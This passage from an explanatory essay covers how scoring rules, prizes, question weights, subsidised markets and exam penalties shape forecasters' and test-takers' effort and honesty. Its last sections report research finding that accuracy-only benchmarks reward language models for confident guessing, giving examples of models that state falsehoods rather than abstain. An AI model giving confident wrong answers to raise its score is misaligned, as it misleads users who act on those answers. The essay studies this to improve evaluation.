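| 90% | $45 | $60 |
| 50% | $25 | about $6 |

When research is reliable, the single large prize can pay for nearly twice as much of it, because someone who guesses all ten answers has less than one chance in a thousand of winning. When research often fails, even a diligent forecaster has to guess several answers and will probably get nothing. This makes the single prize a poor choice for hard questions, unless the sponsor requires fewer correct answers.

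Hartline and colleagues prove that the better of their two kinds of rule always achieves at least 1/1,091 of the best possible result. This rules out complete failure, but a sponsor can learn almost nothing from such a low bound about how well the rules will work.

There is little evidence about how people respond to any of these rules. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that most mechanisms designed in their field have never been tested empirically, and suggest classrooms as a convenient place to start. The peer-grading failure is a reason to doubt the quadratic rule, but it doesn't show that students would have worked harder if they had been offered a bet instead. The calculations also assume that forecasters work only for the expected payment, but many people on public forecasting sites do research without pay.

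### How high the stakes have to be

If a forecaster starts at 50% on a yes-or-no question and research will move the estimate up or down by d, the research is worth d times the top payment under the bet and d² times the top payment under the Brier-based rule. The table shows how large the top payment must be to justify research that costs $100.

| Research moves the forecast from 50% to | Top payment, bet | Top payment, Brier-based rule |
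|---|---|---|
| 0% or 100% | $200 | $400 |
| 25% or 75% | $400 | $1,600 |
| 40% or 60% | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| 45% or 55% | $2,000 | $40,000 |

Among rules that pay between zero and a fixed maximum, the bet is the best at motivating research, so no other such rule can motivate the same research with a lower maximum. When even good research would reveal little about a question, the sponsor has to raise the maximum payment to get much more effort, because a better formula would add little. This doesn't apply to questions that look like coin flips only until someone does an expensive study. If the study settles the answer, the bet makes it worth half the maximum payment.

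Some research usually finds nothing but occasionally reveals the answer. Hartline and colleagues show that if such research costs c and reveals the answer with probability p, the top payment must be at least 2c/p. For $100 of research with a 5% chance of success, that is $4,000. The cheapest rule pays $4,000 for a correct answer, $2,000 for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer. Someone who does no research can collect $2,000 by saying "I don't know", while someone who does the research receives $2,100 on average. The sponsor therefore spends an average of $2,100 to get $100 of research, unless forecasters can lose money, for example by paying an entry fee.

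Few sponsors can afford to pay for research on every question, so they have to decide which forecasts justify the expense. If a question is a fair coin flip, research can't improve the forecast, so no stakes are high enough to make it worthwhile and the sponsor has no reason to want it.

### Forecasters who dislike risk

Higher stakes also mean more risk, and Savage warned that risk can lead forecasters to report probabilities that differ from their beliefs. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give the example of an analyst who earns $100 minus $100 times the Brier loss and believes that a project has a 75% chance of success. Reporting 75% pays $93.75 if the project succeeds and $43.75 if it fails, for an average of $81.25 if the analyst's belief is right. Reporting 50% pays $75 either way. An analyst who dislikes risk enough will report 50%,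 and one who would report 50% whatever the research showed has no reason to do the research.

The simple bet avoids this problem because it has only two possible payments, so anyone who prefers more money to less will choose the likelier side. Liu and Saona prove that such bets are essentially the only payment rules that keep forecasters honest at every level of risk aversion in their model, apart from rules whose payments don't depend on the forecast.

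A moderate dislike of risk can make research more attractive. Suppose a forecaster values an even chance of winning $100 at only $41.50. In Liu and Saona's model, the same person values a 75% chance at about $67.80. Research that improves the odds from 50% to 75% is worth about $26.30 to this forecaster, compared with $25 to someone who cares only about the average payment. The cautious forecaster values it more because it also makes the payment less uncertain. But an extremely cautious person considers only the worst case, which is $0 with or without the research, and so won't pay for it.

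Raising the stakes pushes people towards that extreme. According to Liu and Saona's formula, a prize ten times as large makes the same research worth about $100 to the forecaster in this example, less than four times as much as before. No prize makes it worth more than $100. If the research would move the forecast by only 5 points, the limit is about $15.

The model probably exaggerates this effect, because it assumes that wealth doesn't change how wary people are of a given gamble. Still, the effect is strongest on questions where research reveals little, which are the ones where the sponsor most needs high stakes. A team or company that divides the payment among its members also divides the risk, so it can respond to prizes that would not motivate one cautious person.

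## Giving more weight to questions that matter

A hard question isn't necessarily worth researching. With enough work, a forecaster could better predict which of two villages will win next year's flower competition, but hardly anyone would do anything differently as a result. *The near-term potential of AI forecasting* argues that valuable questions tend to be hard, and need something closer to a research project than the few hours spent on most public forecasts. Even if that is right, a sponsor who pays extra for difficulty alone will also pay for research that nobody uses.

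### What a forecast is worth

The value of information is how much a forecast improves the expected result of someone's decision. Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2023), in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, give the example of a city that will cancel its New Year's Eve fireworks if the chance of a thunderstorm is above 60%. Suppose the city faces these costs:

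| | Storm | No storm |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Go ahead | $100,000 | $0 |

The expected cost of going ahead is $100,000 times the chance of a storm. At a 60% chance, this equals the $60,000 cost of cancelling. If the city thinks the chance is 50%, it goes ahead and expects to lose $50,000.

Suppose a better forecast will move the chance to either 80% or 20%, with equal probability. At 80% the city cancels and loses $60,000. At 20% it goes ahead and expects to lose $20,000. The average loss is $40,000, so the forecast is worth $10,000. A forecast that moves the chance to 55% or 45% is worth nothing, because the city goes ahead in both cases. Even a perfect forecast is worth only $20,000.

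### A score as an average over many decisions

Sponsors often don't know who will use a forecast. The city cancels at 60%, but an airport might act at 20% and a farmer at 5%. A proper scoring rule can be read as the average result of many such decisions.

If a user acts whenever the forecast is above a threshold c, costs can be scaled so that acting needlessly costs c and failing to act when the event happens costs 1 − c. For the city, c is 0.6 and one unit is $100,000, so a needless cancellation costs $60,000 more than going ahead, and a storm during the fireworks costs $40,000 more than cancelling.

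Suppose the users' thresholds lie evenly between 0% and 100%, and the forecast is 70%. If there is no storm, everyone with a threshold below 70% has acted needlessly, and the average loss across all users is 0.7²/2, or 0.245. If there is a storm, everyone with a higher threshold has failed to act, and the average loss is 0.3²/2, or 0.045. These are half the Brier losses of 0.49 and 0.09. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) gives the general form of this relationship. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, credit the mathematics to Shuford and colleagues in 1966 and this interpretation to Schervish in 1989.

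Other proper rules weight the thresholds differently. According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), the log score gives a threshold of c a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), which is about 25 times as large at 1% as at 50%. The log score therefore suits a sponsor whose users take precautions against unlikely disasters. The simple bet that best motivates a single piece of research puts all the weight on one threshold.

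Some medical researchers have criticised the Brier score for counting thresholds that no doctor would use. Flores and colleagues respond with a version that averages only over a plausible range of thresholds, such as 5% to 20% for deciding on a biopsy. Forecasters still can't improve their expected score by misreporting their beliefs, but one who believes 90% would get the same score by saying 50%, since a doctor using any threshold in that range would order the biopsy either way.

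### Weights fixed in advance

The sponsor can favour some questions over others by multiplying each question's whole score by a positive weight, announced before anyone forecasts. Forecasters still have an incentive to be honest on every question, because a positive multiple of a proper score is also proper, but the weights change where they spend their time.

Suppose a forecaster has one free day. Researching question A would move them from 50% to either 90% or 10%, which lowers their expected Brier loss by 0.16. Researching question B would move them only to 70% or 30%, which lowers it by 0.04. With equal weights, they research A. If B has five times the weight, researching it lowers their expected weighted loss by 0.20, so they research B instead.

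Weights can drive forecasters away from the questions the sponsor cares about most if skipping a question earns zero and the score has no baseline. For example, a weight of five raises the expected loss of someone who is 60% sure from 0.24 to 1.2. If the score is instead measured against a 50% forecast, the same person expects a small gain, and the weight makes it larger.

Heavy weights also make a tournament depend more on luck. If 40 questions have a weight of 1 and four unrelated ones have a weight of 10, the total score is about as noisy a measure of skill as the total from 15 equally weighted questions. Such weighting would give people more reason to exaggerate their forecasts under Metaculus's squared prizes.

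The sponsor could set the weights in advance and keep them secret until the questions resolve without making forecasters less honest, provided that the weights don't depend on the outcomes. But forecasters then couldn't use the weights to decide which questions to research.

### Weights set after the outcome

Suppose instead that a question counts double if the event happens. A forecaster with belief p who reports q then has an expected Brier loss of

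2p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

Suppose a question counts twice as much if the event happens. A forecaster who believes the event has probability p then gets the best expected Brier score by reporting 2p/(1 + p), so someone who believes 10% does best to report about 18%. The log score gives the same answer. If the question counts w times as much when the event happens, the best report is wp/(1 − p + wp).

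| Honest belief | Best report if the event counts double | Best report if it counts ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% |
| 10% | 18% | 53% |
| 50% | 67% | 91% |

The flaw in Good Judgment Open's old averaging was a weight of this kind, with w = 26, so someone who believed an event had a 10% chance did best by reporting 74%. Metaculus warns against the same mistake, explaining that the weights on different days of a question must at least "be decided in advance".

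A sponsor who knows the weight can convert a reported 18% back to the forecaster's actual belief of 10%, but only if the forecaster also knew the weight and adjusted for it exactly. Usually nobody announces a weight, and people looking back at a year of forecasts pay most attention to the day of the flood.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, study the effect of judging forecasts only after extreme events. All other outcomes then get zero weight, so always predicting disaster becomes the best strategy. In their simulation of 10,000 cases, only 5% of outcomes were above 1.64. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to each of those forecasts. Over all the cases, the first forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist's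 error was lower, at 1.61 compared with 2.12.

The problem is worst when events are hard to predict. If good forecasts are nearly always close to the outcome, the good forecaster still scores better on the extreme cases. But on hard questions, even an excellent forecaster will usually have given a disaster a low probability.

Forecasters who face a trial only when they miss a disaster have a strong incentive to keep warning of one. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court finally cleared the scientists in 2015. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives an everyday example, in which a shop waits until it sells out of strawberries to ask whether anyone predicted the demand.

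A sponsor who cares about extremes can choose the questions in advance and score the answers every day. For floods, the sponsor could ask for the probability of more than 50 mm of rain, more than 60 mm and so on, without asking about smaller amounts. Dry days still count, so false alarms worsen a forecaster's score. Under such a rule, the good forecaster in Lerch and colleagues' simulation had a loss of 0.018, compared with 0.575 for the extremist. But Lerch and colleagues found little evidence in their simulations that these rules are better than ordinary ones at detecting which forecaster is more skilled, so the reason to use them is the sponsor's interest in extremes.

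### Subsidising a market

On an ordinary betting market, traders can win only what other traders lose, so a question that few people want to bet on attracts little research. The economist Robin Hanson designed a market in which the sponsor supplies the missing money. Anyone can move the price at any time, and the sponsor pays for the improvement in the log score. A trader who moves the price from p₀ to p₁ receives

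b × ln(p₁/p₀) if the event happens, and
b × ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) if it doesn't,

where b is a dollar amount that the sponsor fixes in advance. One of these is always negative, so the trader has to put up money to cover it.

Suppose b is $1,000 and a trader moves the price from 50% to 80%. The trader gains $470 if the event happens and loses $916 if it doesn't. If the trader believes the probability is 80%, the expected profit is $193. The next trader moves the price to 90% and gains $118 if the event happens. In that case, the two traders together receive $588, the same amount one trader would have received for moving the price from 50% to 90%. The intermediate prices cancel out however many trades there are, so the sponsor's total payments depend only on the first and last prices. For a yes-or-no market that opens at 50%, the sponsor can't lose more than b × ln 2, or $693 here.

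A larger b acts like a larger weight. If the research behind an 80% or 20% forecast costs $100, b must be at least $519 for the research to be worthwhile, and at that level the sponsor could lose up to $360. A second trader who does the same research earns nothing because the price has already moved, so the sponsor doesn't pay twice for the same information, as it would if it paid everyone a Baseline score. But traders may hesitate to start research if they expect someone else to finish first.

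The opening price works as a baseline. If the sponsor opens a market on a rare event at its base rate of 5%, the sponsor's largest possible loss rises to 3b, but if the base rate is right, the expected loss is at most 0.2b. Under the formula, someone who trades once does best by moving the price to the probability they believe. Someone who plans to trade again might first move the price the wrong way, hoping others will follow and leave a bigger error to correct.

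### Which questions would change a larger forecast

Sponsors often care about a distant question and need nearer-term ones that bear on it. In *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for nearer-term questions relevant to whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their minds, and wrote 75 forecasting questions from the answers.

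One way to measure a question's value is by how much its answer should improve the expected log score on a larger question. Suppose a forecaster gives the larger event a 10% chance. They also think an earlier event has a 20% chance of happening, and would raise their forecast to 30% if it happened and lower it to 5% if it didn't. Learning whether the earlier event happened would remove 0.064 bits of uncertainty on average, about 14% of their uncertainty about the larger event. If the earlier event would make them certain but had only a one in a thousand chance of happening, the reduction would be less than 1%.

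Eight superforecasters rated 13 of the new questions and 10 popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 new questions scored higher than all the popular ones. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). The best new question, about whether AI systems would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 without the world responding effectively, removed 6.3% of the uncertainty. The best popular question, about whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the alignment of superintelligent AI, removed 0.3%.

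The ninefold difference probably overstates how much the method helps. The same eight superforecasters helped choose which new questions reached the final round, and nobody had written the popular questions to be informative about extinction. One very high rating also raised the average for some questions. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a question's popularity as a measure of its importance.

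The measure also doesn't account for whether research could change a decision. Suppose the city already thinks a storm is 80% likely, and research will move that to 95% or 65%. The research removes 0.11 bits of uncertainty but is worth nothing, because the city cancels the fireworks either way. Research that moves the forecast from 60% to 70% or 50% removes only 0.03 bits but is worth $5,000.

In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can find informative questions. For each of 293 questions on the betting market Polymarket, a model proposed a smaller question that should resolve within a given 30-day period. The researchers then measured how far the market price moved when the smaller question resolved. For the three best models, all since superseded, the average move was 0.013 to 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a randomly chosen moment and 0.129 for the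 largest move in each period.

Small differences in wording mattered a lot. Two models generated questions related to a market on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. One question was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and the other was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The arrests moved the market by 0.135 bits, while the charges, which came four days later, moved it by 0.002 bits.

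The sponsor has to estimate the average size of these price movements beforehand and use that to weight scores on the smaller questions, because weights based on the actual movements would depend on the outcome. In the example of the 10% forecast, the larger forecast moves by 0.22 bits if the earlier event happens and by 0.024 bits if it doesn't. The question would therefore count nine times as much if the event happened, and someone who believed its probability was 20% would get the best expected score by reporting about 70%.

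### Questions that resolve late or never

Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a question series based on the extinction study, has an end date of 1 July 2100. Few people will do research now for points they would receive then. Other important questions never resolve, such as how many people would have died of Covid-19 under a policy the government didn't adopt.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes paying forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. The sponsor divides people with strong track records into two separate groups and pays each person more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median. If each forecaster expects the other group to research the question carefully, the best way to predict that group's median is to research the question carefully too.

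Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other could settle on a lazy answer. In Karger and colleagues' example, three people estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and in each case nobody gains by changing their answer alone. The careful answer is the only stable one if everybody knows that at least one of them will always do the work, and expects careful people to reach the same number.

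Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities a few weeks ahead, such as Covid-19 cases and oil prices. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third at random. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the random-prize group. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of each forecast, the matching group (−0.51) did slightly worse than the accuracy group (−0.61).

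This is good evidence that people will work about as hard to match experts as to match the outcome. It is much weaker evidence about questions a century away, because on short-term questions the experts know a lot and the participants know that they do. If everyone shares the same mistaken assumption about the next century, reciprocal scoring rewards them for it.

Reciprocal scoring also discourages dissent. Someone who has good reasons to believe 30% but expects the other group's median to be 10% scores best by reporting 10%. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams, so that other people are likely to find the same evidence. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. Large teams help with facts that others can look up, but not with an unusual judgment that happens to be right, so the method still rewards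 people for staying with the crowd on questions that are hard because the crowd is wrong.

Sponsors should therefore probably use ordinary scores for any related questions that resolve within a few years, and keep reciprocal scoring for the parts nobody can check, such as how much the answers to the early questions should change the distant forecast.

### When sponsors misjudge importance

Sponsors hire forecasters to learn things they don't know, but that lack of knowledge can also distort the weights they give to questions. As a check, the researchers in the extinction study included a question chosen at random from those that had scored poorly in the first round. It was about AI systems making purchases on their own. In the final round, experts rated seven questions that would resolve by 2030 and ranked this one second, although only four of them rated it.

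People also disagree about which questions matter because they disagree about the larger question. Experts worried about AI thought that knowing whether anyone would build an aligned human-level AI by 2070 would remove 15% of their uncertainty about extinction, while the more sceptical superforecasters thought it would remove 0.4% of theirs. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a similar split, in which the worried group cared most about alignment research and the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harm. A sponsor who sets weights from one group's beliefs will mostly pay for research that could change that group's mind.

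In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest using reciprocal scoring to judge how informative questions are. This would give the judges a reason to think carefully, but it would also favour questions whose importance is already widely accepted.

Writing more questions doesn't solve the problem either. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to produce 1,499 questions. They estimate that only about 4% were too flawed to resolve, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. Their automatic checks covered quality, ambiguity and whether the question could be resolved. To assess whether the questions were consequential, they grouped the questions by topic and looked at the labels.

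Some mistakes in weighting questions do more harm than others. A sponsor that puts a high weight on a question nobody can forecast better than the baseline can expect to pay almost nothing, because baseline scores and subsidised markets reward only improvements. If the question is trivial but people can research it, a high weight wastes money and time. Giving an important question a low weight may be worse, because nobody does the research and the sponsor may never learn what it missed.

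The sponsor can guard against this by keeping the weights moderate and setting aside some money for questions that forecasters suggest. McCaslin and colleagues offered interviewees $1,000 if their interview led to one of the most valuable questions. But if people can also earn money by answering the questions they suggest, they have a reason to suggest ones they have already researched.

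## Penalties for wrong answers and credit for saying "I don't know"

Exams and most tests of AI systems ask for an answer instead of a probability. Each response is marked right, wrong or blank, so the examiner doesn't see how confident the test-taker was. But the marks for wrong answers and blanks determine how confident a test-taker must be for answering to give a higher expected score than leaving the question blank.

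### The confidence threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ points. Someone whose best answer has a probability p of being right expects to score

p − λ(1 − p)

by giving it. This is more than 0 when

p > λ/(1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold above which answering has a higher expected score than abstaining. To set a threshold of t, an examiner should therefore deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer.

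| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +0.6 | +0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | +0.2 | +0.9 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | +0.5 |

The examiner can set the same threshold by giving t points for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, only someone who is more than 75% sure should answer. Test-takers should answer the same questions under both schemes, but with credit for "I don't know", someone who gives that response to every question scores 75%.

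Massengill and Shuford (1966), in *A Logical Analysis of Guessing*, worked out the best answering strategies for six ways of marking tests. Computer scientists usually credit the threshold to Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, which studies pattern-recognition systems that can reject an item instead of classifying it. For example, a machine that reads handwriting should reject a letter if the probability of its most likely reading is below a threshold, which depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection. Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the number of rejections at each threshold. If raising the threshold from 80% to 81% makes the machine reject another 100 letters, its most likely reading of each had about an 80% chance of being right, so it would have misread about 20 of them.

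All this assumes that the system's probabilities are accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer the best when they contain errors, and proposes using a different threshold for each category. Overconfidence loses more points when the penalty is high. If a system gives its answers an 80% chance of being right but only 60% are, it loses an average of 0.6 points per answer with a penalty of 3.

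### A century of marking exams

Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, found 21 ways of marking multiple-choice questions in 258 sources. One of the most common is the correction for guessing, which Holzinger described in 1924. It deducts 1/(n − 1) points for a wrong answer on a question with n options. With five options the penalty is a quarter of a point, so a blind guess has a 20% chance of earning 1 point and an 80% chance of losing 0.25, for an average of zero.

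The threshold is then also 20%, so the correction removes the expected gain from blind guessing but never makes guessing lose points on average. Someone who can rule out one of the five options has at least a 25% chance of being right and expects to gain about 0.06 points by guessing.

Other rules were much harsher. One rule for questions with two options took off three points for each error, which sets the threshold at 75%. Another gave 0.7 points for a blank and took off one point for an error, which sets it at 85%. The strangest rule, a "fair penalty" from 2007, gives 0.8 points for a wrong answer to a question with five options and nothing for a blank, so even a wrong guess scores more than admitting that you don't know.

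Exams that used the correction for guessing typically also told students not to guess. Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993), in *To Guess or Not to Guess*, pointed out that this was bad advice, because answering is always at least as good as leaving a blank for a student who wants the highest expected score. They also argued that adequate instructions are very hard to write for students who are not fully rational or who want something other than the highest expected score. They recommended counting only the right answers.

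The first of these arguments works only because the penalty is so small. With a penalty large enough to raise the threshold to 75%, a student who is 40% sure should leave the question blank. The argument about instructions applies to any penalty.

The SAT, a US college entrance exam, used to deduct a quarter of a point for each wrong answer. Inside Higher Ed reported that students played "strategy games" to decide when they had ruled out enough options to make a guess worthwhile. On a question with five options, ruling out one was enough. In March 2014, College Board (2014), which owns the exam, announced that it would drop the penalty from spring 2016. It called the new system simpler and more transparent, and encouraged students to answer every question.

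### Who leaves questions blank

When wrong answers carry a penalty, a student's mark depends partly on their willingness to take risks. Baldiga (2014), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, gave people practice questions from SAT history tests and varied whether wrong answers cost points. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty, but women answered significantly fewer questions than men when there was one. The women and men knew the material equally well and were equally confident. Differences in attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap. Among people with the same knowledge, those who skipped questions got significantly lower scores.

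Some people also seem to consider guessing slightly dishonest. The blog post *Shut Up And Guess* describes a student who said he objected to guessing on moral grounds, then guessed on quite a few questions when a later test had no penalty for wrong answers.

Credit for blanks can have the same effect as a penalty. Iriberri and Rey-Biel, in *Brave Boys and Play-It-Safe Girls*, used about 10,000 maths tests in which wrong answers always scored 0. Blanks scored 0 on half of the questions and earned a point on the other half. Girls left 0.17 standard deviations more blanks than boys even where a guess could not lower their score. The gap grew by another 0.14 standard deviations when blanks earned a point, and this lowered girls by about ten places in the ranking.

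Real exams give mixed evidence on how much this matters. In *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*, Coffman and Klinowski (2020) studied Chile's national university entrance exam, which stopped penalising wrong answers. After the change, the gender gap in skipped questions shrank, and so did the gaps in scores, mainly among the strongest students.

Funk and Perrone (2016), in *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, found no such harm when they randomly varied which questions carried penalties in a microeconomics exam for more than 500 Spanish students. Women did better than men on both parts of the exam, and their lead was larger on the part with penalties. Students who disliked risk answered differently, but this did not affect their overall scores.

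Akyol and colleagues (2022), in *Hit or miss?*, studied Turkey's university entrance exam without seeing anyone's individual answers. They used the distribution of total scores, because penalties and skipping make some totals much more common than others. With a quarter-point penalty, for instance, people who answer everything can only get totals that are 1.25 points apart, so a total in between shows that someone skipped a question. They estimated that women and high-ability students were more averse to risk, but this had only a small effect on scores. A higher penalty would make the exam more precise and hardly change its gender bias.

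These results may be easier to reconcile than they look, because the number of points a student loses by leaving a question blank depends on how likely their guess was to be right. With five options and a quarter-point penalty, skipping a question loses 0.06 points on average if the guess had a 25% chance of being right, and 0.375 if it had a 50% chance. Timid students therefore lose very little if they skip only the questions they have almost no idea how to answer.

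*Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests* reports three experiments in which people said how certain they would need to be before answering a question. Their willingness to guess depended on how the experimenters framed the scoring rule. A penalty for wrong answers and an equivalent credit for blanks may therefore produce different behaviour, at least in people.

### Why AI systems learn to guess

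Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods confidently, which researchers call hallucination. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), by a group from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, blamed this partly on how benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, treat "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published the argument in *Nature*, with new experiments, as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

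The first part of the argument concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word of a huge collection of text. This produces errors even if the text contains none. A language model can sort true statements from false ones by labelling a statement true if it gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated model generates errors at a rate at least roughly twice its error rate on this sorting task. A model that has never seen someone's birthday can't distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

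Developers then train the model further to remove such errors. But they also want it to do well on benchmarks. A benchmark that counts only right answers has a threshold of 0%, so an answer with a one in a thousand chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks. Nine marked each answer, or each part of it, right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". These included Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, and SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software bugs. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a response that doesn't help the user, and a 5 or 6 for a fair response that contains hallucinations.

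They also compared two of OpenAI's smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Right minus wrong | −4.8 | −56.2 |

o4-mini has the higher accuracy, even though it is wrong more than three-quarters of the time. A penalty of 0.09 points per error, which corresponds to a threshold of about 8%, would put GPT-5-mini ahead. A lack of knowledge does not explain GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy. When the researchers told both models that there was no penalty and that they should make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

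This clearly shows that accuracy can favour the less reliable model. It is weaker evidence that benchmarks are why hallucinations persist, because nobody has compared developers judged on accuracy with similar developers judged on something else. The explanation is still plausible, since companies choose between versions of a model partly by benchmark scores.

### Stating the penalty in the question

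Kalai and colleagues propose stating the marking scheme in each question. The instructions might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a mistake costs 3 points and "I don't know" scores 0. (*Why language models hallucinate* gives this penalty as 2, which would set the threshold at 67%.) They want existing benchmarks to do this, since developers can ignore a separate hallucination test if the well-known benchmarks still reward guessing.

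Stating the penalty also avoids an argument about how large it should be. If the penalty is hidden, a high one favors cautious models and a low one favors bold models. A model that is told the penalty can adjust how often it answers, so one model can be the best at every penalty, and even a randomly chosen penalty is fair.

In February 2026, the researchers tested this on SimpleQA with four models. They also tried a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers each question twice and says "I don't know" if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table shows the average score per question with a penalty of 1.

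| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Not stated, with consistency check | Stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty helped every model, but for all except Grok 4, the consistency check alone helped at least as much. The check also lowered ordinary accuracy when the marking scheme was not stated, from 49% to 36% for Grok 4, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would not use it.

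Kalai and colleagues report that the check improved scores at every stated penalty, including zero. The result for zero is less impressive than it sounds, because there the model picked the better of its two answers when they disagreed, instead of abstaining as it did at the other penalties.

The models nearly always abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. Without the consistency check, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by saying "I don't know" to every question. Stating the threshold doesn't help much if a model can't estimate how likely its answer is to be right. These results don't show whether training on such penalties would fix this.

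Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot a question. The harm from a wrong answer also varies. In their example, making up what an acronym stands for does less harm than making up an elevator's capacity limit. A model could follow stated thresholds perfectly and still misjudge how careful to be with the elevator question. Tests that don't state the penalty are closer to ordinary use and could in principle check whether the model judges the stakes correctly, but someone must then decide how harmful each error is.

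### Benchmarks that penalise errors

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched a benchmark that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The score runs from −100 to 100, and "I don't know" counts as zero, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 50%.

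The net score ranked models differently from accuracy from the start. When the benchmark launched, xAI's Grok 4 was the most accurate model, but Anthropic's models led on the net score because they gave fewer wrong answers, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). Soon afterwards, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models had scored above zero, and that the best had scored just 13.

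Models have improved greatly since then. In October 2026, the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. On accuracy alone, Fable 5.1 ranks first with 68%.

The published figures imply that Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, while Fable 5.1 answered 22% wrongly. The table shows how the two would compare under other penalties if their answers stayed the same.

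| Penalty for a wrong answer | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 1 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 45 | 2 |
| 9 | 18 | −130 |

The ranking changes at a penalty of about 0.54, or a threshold of 35%. On these figures, Fable 5.1 is the better choice for someone who wants a quick suggestion they can easily check, and Gemini 4 Carbon is better for someone who will act on the answer without checking it. Fable 5.1 might do much better at the higher penalties if the question stated the penalty, because it could then decline to answer more often.

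Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of a model's responses, excluding correct ones, that are wrong answers. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but its net score is no higher than 46, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly. Earlier in 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the list, at 1%.

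A model can achieve a low hallucination rate by answering very few questions. *Why language models hallucinate* describes a system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. This system shows that hallucinations are not inevitable, because it would never hallucinate, but it wouldn't be very useful. Unlike the hallucination rate, the net score gives a model some incentive to answer.

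### What a single threshold throws away

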